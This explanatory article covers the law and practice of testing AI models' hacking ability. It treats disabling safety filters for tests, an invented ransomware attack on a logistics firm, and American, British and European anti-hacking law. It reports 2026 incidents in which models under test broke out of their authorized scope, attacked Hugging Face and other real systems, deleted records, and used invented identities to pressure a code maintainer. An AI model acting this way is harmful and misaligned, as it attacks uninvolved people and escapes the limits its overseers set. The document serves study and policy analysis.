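# What the law allows evaluators to test when they measure AI hacking ability

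## What is a cyber capability evaluation, and where does it meet the law?

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can carry out the tasks of an attack on computer systems, such as finding a flaw in a program or using a stolen password to move from one machine to the next. AI companies and governments run these tests on the most capable models, usually before release. The model normally works as an agent, which means it acts in many steps and uses tools such as a command line or a browser. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) records how far it gets.

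Running an attack program against a server in one's own laboratory is ordinary research, but running it against a stranger's server is an offence in the United States, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Union. A research purpose does not by itself make it lawful. Evaluators therefore work mostly with imitations of real targets, and how much they learn depends on how accurate those imitations are.

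### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers run many of the tests themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had 141,006 test runs to review in July 2026, when it searched for any in which a model could have reached the internet. Developers also hire contractors such as Irregular, a security company that builds test environments and runs evaluations for Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

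Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after deployment, as its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* sets out. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. The two sometimes work together, as they did for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled a framework for testing advanced American models, and that developers can choose whether to join. Nonprofits such as the research institute RAND run smaller studies. Academic teams often contribute the test sets. For example, Stanford researchers drew on four hacking competitions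 to create Cybench, the set of 40 exercises that Anthropic began with.

A good deal hangs on the results. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had jumped so far, and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work. OpenAI ties such choices to a written threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

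- it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out this level for a coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the reasoning. Days later the company offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger safeguards that followed and the decision to initially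 limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The model came out on 3 September.

Both conditions in that threshold concern hardened targets, and the first names real-world systems outright. The evidence for them comes from laboratories.

### Three forms of test

The narrowest form is the single-skill benchmark, which scores one ability over many similar problems. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 41 published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the target do something its owner never intended. Graders award credit in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that the score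 is inflated. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. The company then tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and it still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a capture-the-flag task, the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a prepared system. The model typically gets a fictional scenario, is told that the flag is on another machine in the network, and chooses its own method. The format is popular partly because scoring only requires checking whether the model has the flag, but it is becoming less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired its in-house set because its models had become too good at it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) gave AI agents the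 same challenges that the team had earlier set for people with AI assistance. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance, including the harder ones that the people had almost never solved.

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines built to be attacked. It tests whether a model can sustain a long operation, recover from mistakes and combine skills. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network in which the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that the model starts with initial access, so the range does not measure how an attacker would gain it. Models have since been tested on harder ranges, and two of them solved the hardest in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

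These forms overlap, since many benchmarks use flags for scoring, and they do not cover everything. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) also lists written knowledge tests, forecasts, and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps a human attacker. A variant that uses real products in a laboratory matters more for the law. In one such test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code and working copies of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had one for the official release. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite also tests models on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, though OpenAI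 adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs might reveal more ability. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the evaluator allows. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on its suite of narrow tasks so that it can compare models over time. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million, and it found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

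### Why evaluators switch off the filters

The protections on a publicly available model usually include a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks requests for help with an attack. Evaluators often disable it because, with the filter running, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the filter blocked the requests. The developer needs to know which it is to decide how strong its safeguards must be.

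Protections may also fail. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. An attacker who gets past the refusals and the filter can use the model's full ability, so that ability is the one worth measuring. OpenAI (2026) says that tests with lowered safeguards serve "to measure underlying capability". Some evaluators go further and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse.

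This method is risky because it runs a model capable of hacking without the safeguards that would stop it in ordinary use. Anthropic concedes that this is safe only if the test environment is properly sealed. Several times in 2026, the environment was not properly sealed, and models under test broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the test.

### The eight stages of an attack

Security specialists divide an attack into stages, often called a "kill chain", but differ on how many there are. The defence company Lockheed Martin counts seven. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by an American nonprofit, has 14 "tactics", which DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* condenses into five phases. The five phases don't list the attacker's preparations separately, although these matter a great deal to the law. F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?* explains that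 preparation can mean creating or buying what the attack needs, but also compromising or stealing it. A division into eight stages treats preparation as a separate stage.

| Stage | What the attacker does | MITRE tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Target research | Gathers information on the victim's staff, software and machines | Reconnaissance |
| Acquiring infrastructure | Obtains the accounts, servers and tools for the attack, honestly or otherwise | Resource development |
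| Initial access | Gets into the victim's systems for the first time | Initial access |
| Establishing a foothold | Runs its own code there and makes sure it can return | Execution, persistence |
| Spreading through the network | Finds passwords, gains higher privileges, moves to more valuable machines | Privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement |
| Avoiding detection | Hides its activity from security software and staff | Defense evasion |
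| Remote command | Sends instructions to the captured machines from outside | Command and control |
| Final effect | Steals, alters, locks or destroys what it came for | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

Attackers don't follow the eight stages in strict order. They try to avoid detection throughout, and they go back to research when they get stuck. An end-to-end intrusion is an attack that goes through all eight stages, from choosing a target to the final effect.

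### An attack on a logistics firm

In an invented case, a mid-sized logistics firm moves goods for a few thousand customers. It runs its booking and dispatch systems on machines rented from a cloud host, and its developers, like most, build on free components from a public software registry. A criminal gives an AI agent a single instruction, which is to make the firm pay.

The agent starts with target research. It reads the firm's website and job advertisements to learn what software the firm uses, picks out a developer who writes about his work online, and probes the firm's internet-facing machines, which belong to the cloud host. It then acquires infrastructure by breaking into a poorly protected office computer at a dental practice abroad, to use as a relay, and uploading a malicious package to the registry with a name similar to that of a component the firm uses. Neither the dentist nor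 the strangers who may install the package by mistake have any connection with the firm. During one poorly isolated test, a Claude model published a package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

The agent gains initial access by writing to the developer, posing as one of the firm's customers, and asking him to install the package to fix a fault in an order feed. Once he installs it, the agent can run code on his laptop, and it establishes a foothold by adding a program that restarts whenever the laptop does. Passwords saved on the laptop let it spread to the booking system and from there to dispatch. To avoid detection, it deletes log entries and works only during the developer's working hours. For remote command it uses the dentist's computer, so the firm's security staff see traffic to an address that looks harmless. For the final effect, the agent copies the customers' names,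 addresses and shipment records, then demands a ransom after locking the dispatch system, which stops the lorries and delays customers' goods.

The attack targeted one firm, but it also used or harmed the property of the cloud host, the registry and the dentist, deceived an employee, and exposed the customers' data.

### Machines the evaluator owns, and everyone else's

An evaluator could rebuild most of this on its own machines. It would set up a laptop, booking system and dispatch system, run a private copy of the registry, use another machine as the dentist's computer, and have a script or a colleague play the developer. The main anti-hacking laws of the United States and the United Kingdom, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA), depend on authorization, which means permission to access or alter a computer system, given by someone entitled to give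 it. The evaluator can give itself that permission for machines it owns, so these laws place few limits on such a test. The same is true of an attack on a copy of a real browser installed in the laboratory, even if the flaw it exploits is real. Other rules can still apply. Export controls cover some tools regardless of who owns the machines, and an evaluator that rents its range from a cloud provider must also consider the provider's terms.

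The legal position changes if the test targets the real firm, even with the firm's consent. Companies often hire penetration testers, specialists who attack a client's systems under contract. But the logistics firm can authorize attacks only on what it owns. It cannot authorize anyone to enter the dentist's computer or put malicious code on the public registry, and its right to permit attacks on rented machines depends on the cloud host. The developer and the customers have not agreed either. A faithful copy of the attack would need consent from all of these parties, and asking the developer beforehand would spoil the deception that the test was meant to measure.

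Some tests take place on a simulated network but can still affect real systems. AISI gave agents on a simulated network live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had permission to attack only the simulated network, a limit that OpenAI calls the "authorization boundary". In some runs, agents crossed it and acted against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has resumed most of its work with tighter controls on internet access. Those controls probably make the tests less like a real attack.

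## What do anti-hacking laws forbid, and whose permission makes a test lawful?

Permission is central to American, British and European anti-hacking laws, but they differ in what a person must know or intend to commit an offence. When an attack crosses machines that belong to several owners, it is often unclear how much of the attack one owner's permission covers.

### The American offences

The CFAA applies to any "protected computer". Govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030* defines this to include every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce. In practice, this covers nearly anything an agent can reach online. Four of the offences matter most to a tester.

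| Offence | What the person does | State of mind | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information | Intends the access | One year; five in aggravated cases |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program, code or command that causes damage without authorization | Knows of the sending and intends the damage | Ten years if a listed harm follows, more for serious injury or death, otherwise one |
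| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorization and so causes damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage | Five years if a listed harm follows, otherwise one |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorization and so causes damage and loss | Intends the access; the damage can be an accident | One year |

An (a)(2) offence is aggravated if the person acts for commercial advantage or private gain, acts to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtains information worth more than $5,000. A developer that tests a model it plans to sell might meet the first condition. The listed harms for the damage offences include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. A malicious package on a public registry could damage that many computers within an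 hour.

Damage means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or of a system, so deleting a log entry probably counts. The intentional grade does not require access, so a person can commit it by flooding a server with traffic or publishing destructive code for others to install. The other two grades require a deliberate break-in and differ in the intruder's attitude to the harm. The reckless grade covers an intruder who saw the risk and went ahead. Care is no defence to the last grade, which makes it a problem for careful evaluators. It covers an intruder who took every care but still crashed the server, if the crash also caused the victim a loss.

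The two break-in grades do not cover a person who only exceeds authorized access. Suppose a firm lets a tester into a server but keeps the payroll folder locked, and the tester gets into that folder and accidentally corrupts it. The tester has probably committed the (a)(2) offence but not a damage offence. If the tester then enters a server the firm never agreed to include, that is access without authorization, and all four offences are possible. It is harder to say what it means for a tester to intend an access that an AI agent chose for itself.

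Attempts and conspiracies are also offences, so failing to break in is not a defence. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized police and intelligence work but not research. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not change the statute or prevent victims from suing.

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue for compensation or an injunction within two years, but only if the conduct involved at least one of the five listed harms that allow a civil suit. The easiest to show is a loss of $5,000 in a year, since loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system. Facebook spent $200,000 responding after Glen Mangham broke into its computers and altered some of its programs, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors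 in England and Wales. A victim whose case rests solely on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic losses.

### When does a person have authorization?

The CFAA does not define "authorization", so courts have had to define it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

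The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It described authorization as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either may or may not enter a computer or a part of it, such as a folder. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his reason for going there was irrelevant. The majority added that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals, including employees who check sports scores at work.

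Under the ruling, someone with permission to enter a system does not become a hacker by having a bad motive, or an unusual one such as measuring an AI model. By the same reasoning, a good motive presumably does not excuse a tester who enters without permission.

In a footnote, the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers such as passwords can make access unauthorized, or whether contracts and written policies can as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) discusses several readings. Written rules might count when they put a whole area off limits, but not when they only restrict the reasons for entering it. On that reading, an employee could break the law by playing solitaire if company policy banned everyone from the games folder. Or the test might be mostly technical, with written terms helping to show what a barrier means. For example,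 a password may not count as a barrier to people the owner has shared it with and invited to use it. A company might also be able to withdraw permission by letter without changing any technical setting. Penetration-testing contracts contain many written limits, such as which addresses may be tested, at what hours, and whether customer records are off limits. American law does not make clear which of these limits a tester could go to prison for ignoring.

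In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered whether a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles in bulk would be acting "without authorization" if it continued after LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The judges compared the offence to breaking and entering, which is hard to apply to a page that anyone with a browser can open. On this view, the CFAA protects computers that require permission to access, and a public website does not require any, even if its owner objects to one particular visitor.

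The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found only a "serious question" in hiQ's favour because it was ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. Courts elsewhere need not follow its ruling. Even so, an agent that reads a target's website and its employees' public profiles is fairly safe under the CFAA, but one that guesses passwords on the site's login page is not.

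### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

An agent often acts with one party's permission and against another's wishes. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on this when it took up Amazon v. Perplexity in 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can carry out tasks by itself, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Customers used the Assistant to shop in their own password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued when it did not.

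Amazon won the first round on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization, whether or not the account holders had agreed. She relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that decision, a platform can revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

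The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June. Soon afterwards, Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Supreme Court cited in Van Buren, suggested how courts should treat borrowed accounts in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026). In his view, someone who uses another person's password has that person's authorization only while acting as their agent, in the ordinary legal sense of a representative. He compares this to a business owner who gives an employee his house key to feed the pets. The employee may go in, but only within the limits of the owner's permission. Under this test, a user's consent could be enough for an AI shopping assistant, as long as the assistant did only what the user asked.

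On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The users had accessed them through their own computers, and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". This distinguished the case from Power Ventures. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people who use agents to criminal charges. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

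It is therefore still unsettled whether a user's permission is enough when the platform refuses. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the judges did not rule on authorization or the $5,000 loss. They also left room for a case where a developer controls its agent so closely that the developer is the one accessing the site. They noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users.

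The ruling does little to protect evaluators, because Perplexity won on the ground that other people were using its tool on their own computers. An evaluator that runs an agent from its own servers and gives it instructions is both the user and the operator, so a court would probably treat the access as the evaluator's. Relying on an account holder's permission is also risky. If an employee of a consenting firm lends the agent a login to an outside service, that service may still be entitled to refuse access.

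### The British offences

A person can commit an offence under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* without gaining access to anything. The offence consists of causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The computer that performs the function can be the offender's own. The intent need not concern a particular machine, so telling an agent to break into whatever vulnerable server it can find would be enough.

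The law protects testers mainly by requiring that an offender know the access is unauthorised. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that recklessness is not sufficient under section 1, so a tester who honestly but wrongly believes that the client controls a server does not commit the offence. The maximum sentence under section 1 is two years in prison. It rises to five years under section 2 if the person broke in to commit or assist a further serious crime, such as theft or blackmail.

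Section 3 covers interference with computers through unauthorized acts. The person must know that the act is unauthorized, so carelessness about permission is not enough. They must also intend to impair the computer or its data, or be reckless about doing so, but the impairment need not occur. Temporary impairment counts, and so does causing an act instead of doing it directly. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A separate offence, section 3ZA, covers acts that cause or seriously risk grave damage, for example to transport or health services, and carries up to 14 years in prison, or life in the worst cases.

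Courts have read impairment widely. In the 2002 case Zezev, the High Court held that data is less reliable when a computer records it as coming from the wrong person. Reduced reliability is one of the forms of impairment in section 3. An agent that forges the sender of an email could therefore meet the impairment part of the offence without breaking anything.

The British law on tools is broader than the American one. The CFAA punishes trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, but it has no general offence of making attack software. Under section 3A of the CMA, a person commits an offence in any of these ways:

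- making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool, intending it for use in an offence under section 1, 3 or 3ZA;
- supplying or offering a tool, believing that someone is likely to use it in such an offence;
- obtaining a tool to use it in such an offence, or to pass it on for that purpose.

An evaluator that writes exploits for its own test range does not intend them to be used for a crime. Sharing them is riskier, because believing that misuse is likely is enough for an offence, although mere suspicion is not. The Crown Prosecution Service asks prosecutors to consider what the tool does, whether many people use it lawfully, and who received it. Sharing a tool with a closed, vetted list of security professionals looks better than posting it on an open web page. A "tool" can be any program or data in electronic form. That presumably includes an AI model with its filters removed, so an evaluator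 should take the same care over who gets a copy.

The CMA is clearer than the CFAA about whose permission counts. Access is unauthorized unless the person is entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data, or has consent from someone who is. For an act under section 3, consent must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act is done. Consent must also cover access "of the kind in question", so permission to scan a server for weaknesses does not cover reading the payroll data stored on it.

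British courts have decided cases similar to Van Buren. In Bignell (1998), two police officers asked an operator to search the national police computer for their private purposes, and the court found no section 1 offence. In Allison, the House of Lords later agreed with that result because, on one view of the facts, the operator had only answered requests of a kind he was allowed to answer. But it held that section 1 did apply to an employee who could open certain client accounts and knowingly obtained data beyond her authority. The employer must have clearly defined the limits of that authority, and prosecutors look at the employment contract, spoken advice and office practice to establish what they were. Written limits in a testing contract therefore probably carry more weight in Britain than they are certain to carry in America.

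The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (CMA) applies if either the person or the target computer is in the UK, so it covers a tester in London who attacks a server in Brazil as well as one in California who attacks a server in Leeds. On 10 September 2026, the CMA had no defence for security research, though it preserved powers that other laws give to the police and other authorities. It also gave victims no right to sue.

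### The European template

European laws largely follow the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention. It requires the states that join it to criminalize four kinds of intentional conduct "without right": access to a computer system, interception of private transmissions, damage to data, and serious hindrance of a system. States can narrow some of these offences, so the same test can be a crime in one country and lawful in another. For example, a state may punish access only where the intruder gets past a security measure or has a dishonest intent, and may punish damage to data only where it causes serious harm.

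Article 6 of the Convention requires states to punish people who make, sell, obtain or distribute attack programs or stolen passwords with the intent that someone use them in one of these offences. It excludes tools meant for other purposes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This comes close to an exemption for evaluators who hold exploits to use on consenting targets, but it doesn't protect them if they run an exploit on a system without the owner's consent.

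EU Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, sets similar minimum rules for member states. They must punish anyone who intentionally accesses a system without right by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. They must also punish interference with systems and data, interception, and the production or distribution of tools intended for these offences. The owner or another right-holder of the system, or of part of it, can give permission. The preamble gives the example of someone who is assigned by a company to test its own security and acts without criminal intent. Member states may set stricter rules, so an evaluator with targets in several countries has to check each country's law.

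### What a testing contract can authorize

A penetration-testing contract makes an attack lawful by giving the testers the client's consent. It normally lists the systems they may attack, the dates, the methods, and a person to call if something goes wrong. The client can consent only to attacks on systems it controls, and few companies control all the systems they depend on.

Rented machines are the most common complication. A cloud customer controls its own programs and data, while the host controls the hardware, the network, and the software that divides each physical machine among customers. The largest hosts, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, have for years let customers test their own resources without asking first, although Amazon limits this to certain services. The hosts forbid tests that affect other customers and restrict denial-of-service attacks, which flood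 a machine with traffic until it stops responding.

Human testers can read these rules and follow them, but an agent told to find its own way in might break out of the rented machine into the software beneath it. That would show impressive skill, but it would also be an attack on the host and on every customer who shares the hardware, which the client's signed permission does not cover. Telling the agent where to stop may not be enough to prevent this, as AISI found in its own tests.

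Attackers also use services where the client only has an account, such as email, social networks and code repositories. The client can offer its own account but cannot waive the platform's rules. Breaking those rules is probably not a federal crime in itself. In Van Buren, one of the U.S. Supreme Court's objections to the government's reading of the law was that it would criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook. A platform can still close the evaluator's account or sue for breach of contract. If it also sends a formal refusal, the evaluator faces the question that Amazon v. Perplexity left open.

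The client's data may include facts about other people. Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to deliberately or recklessly obtain personal data without consent from the data controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data. A company is usually the controller of its own customer records, so it can consent. But it still owes those customers duties under data-protection law, and it would need a good justification for letting an agent copy their records to an AI company's servers, possibly in another country. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by planting invented records for the agent to find.

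Separate rules apply to reading messages in transit. The Crown Prosecution Service lists unlawful interception, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, among the charges that prosecutors can consider in hacking cases. In the UK, whoever controls a private network, such as an office network, can consent to interception on it, but this does not extend to the public internet. Under American federal law, the consent of one party to a conversation is generally enough, though some states require everyone's. An agent that searches a client's network traffic for passwords will also pick up messages from suppliers, customers and employees' families who have not consented.

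### Consent in the attack on the logistics firm

Suppose an evaluator wants to repeat the attack on the logistics firm, this time on its real systems, and the firm's directors agree in writing. Their agreement fully covers some stages of the attack but barely covers others.

| Stage | Whose consent the evaluator needs | Can the evaluator realistically get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target research | Nobody's to read public pages; the firm's to probe its machines, within the cloud host's rules | Yes |
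| Acquiring infrastructure | The dentist's for the relay; for the malicious package, the registry's and that of everyone who might install it | No |
| Initial access | The firm's for the laptop and the mail system | Yes, if the package comes from a private server |
| Establishing a foothold | The firm's | Yes |
| Spreading through the network | The firm's, within the host's rules; for any outside account, the account holder's and perhaps the service's | Yes for the firm's own systems, rarely for the rest |
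| Avoiding detection | The firm's, including permission to delete its logs | Yes, and the directors need not warn the security staff |
| Remote command | The dentist's | No, though the evaluator can use a server of its own |
| Final effect | The firm's, for both the copying and the locking; data-protection law also applies to the customer records | In law yes, but the firm will probably refuse to have its live system locked |

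An evaluator working in Britain would commit a section 1 offence by breaking into the dentist's computer, wherever the dental practice is. The CFAA would also apply if the computer's use affected American commerce. The dentist might agree to the test if the evaluator offered to pay him, but the agent would then be using a machine that someone had arranged for it. The test would no longer measure whether the agent can find and take over a stranger's computer.

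Consent for the malicious package is harder to get. The registry's operator could in theory agree to host it, although keeping such packages out is part of the operator's job. The strangers who install it by mistake cannot agree beforehand, because nobody knows who they are until the code is running on their machines. The evaluator would also struggle to call those infections accidental after letting the agent choose a name that people confuse with a real component's.

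Under anti-hacking law, the firm can authorize the intrusion into the developer's laptop without telling him, because it owns the machine. Companies often send their staff fake phishing messages on this basis. But the firm cannot authorize the agent to log in to his private accounts, such as his personal email, even if the agent finds the password saved on the laptop. The agent should also pose as an invented customer, because a real one would have reason to object to the use of its name.

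At the final stage the firm can consent but has good reasons not to. The intentional-damage offence in the CFAA requires damage "without authorization", so the directors could lawfully authorize the agent to lock the dispatch system, but doing so would stop the lorries. Customers would have no claim under the CFAA, because nobody would have violated it, though they could still hold the firm to its delivery contracts. A sensible director would instead offer the evaluator a copy of the dispatch system with invented customer records.

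## Who is liable when a model under test attacks a real system?

A testing contract protects an evaluator only while its agent stays on the systems named in the contract. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked outsiders' systems without being asked to. Anti-hacking laws mostly punish access that a person intends or knows to be unauthorized, so it is doubtful that they apply to an evaluator whose agent chose the target itself.

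### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a service that supplied them with software, Anthropic's agents used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

The most serious attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a program to retrieve a flag. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained full control of one server, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's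 messaging platform. In its first account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another to store data. The agent in the invented attack on the logistics firm used the dentist's computer in much the same way.

Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a model broke into real systems. In the first, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had deleted records. The second case was the malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into that company's database.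 In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

The review missed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

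AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages with harmful files attached. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

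| Evaluator | When the agents acted | Who noticed first | Whom the evaluator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026, after unapproved internet access from May | Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July | Hugging Face, by 21 July, and the owners of the other services |
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April onwards | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | Irregular and the three organisations then known, from 27 July; the other affected parties later |
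| AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI's security team, from unusual outgoing traffic | GitHub, the users whom the agents had approached, and other affected parties |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI says an internal alert on 19 July led it to the agents and, a day later, to the connection with Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asserts that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before OpenAI found out. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had also alerted the FBI by then.

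### Can a company intend what its model chose to do?

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by hand, prosecutors would have had a simple case. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sorts the harder cases by what the user asked for. A user who tells an agent to hack a stranger is guilty, because the agent is only an instrument. If the instructions are broad or vague, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable. If the operator could not reasonably have anticipated it, intent is much harder to prove, unless the operator had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. All three evaluators had disabled safety controls, because these tests are run without them.

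If a court treats the agent as the evaluator's tool, as the Perplexity ruling suggests, the access counts as the evaluator's. But this makes intent harder to prove, because a tool has no state of mind for a court to attribute to its owner, whereas a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of work. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. That statement would be damning if an employee had written it, but coming from a model it is evidence of what the software was likely to do, and a prosecutor would still need to prove that a person intended the access.

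Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that the CFAA's reckless-damage offence could fill the gap. They argue that a company takes a known risk when it disables the safeguards on a capable hacking model and runs it in an environment with some link to the outside. However, the offence still requires intentional access. Evidence that OpenAI knowingly put other people's systems at risk would help to prove that it was reckless about the damage, but not that it intended to break in.

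A prosecutor could reply that the evaluators did intend a break-in, because they ordered one, and that it doesn't matter which computer the agent broke into. Criminal law sometimes works this way. A person who shoots at one victim and kills another is still a murderer. But shooting at the first victim was already a crime, whereas attacking the evaluators' own test machine is lawful. It would be a considerable stretch to treat their lawful intention as a criminal one.

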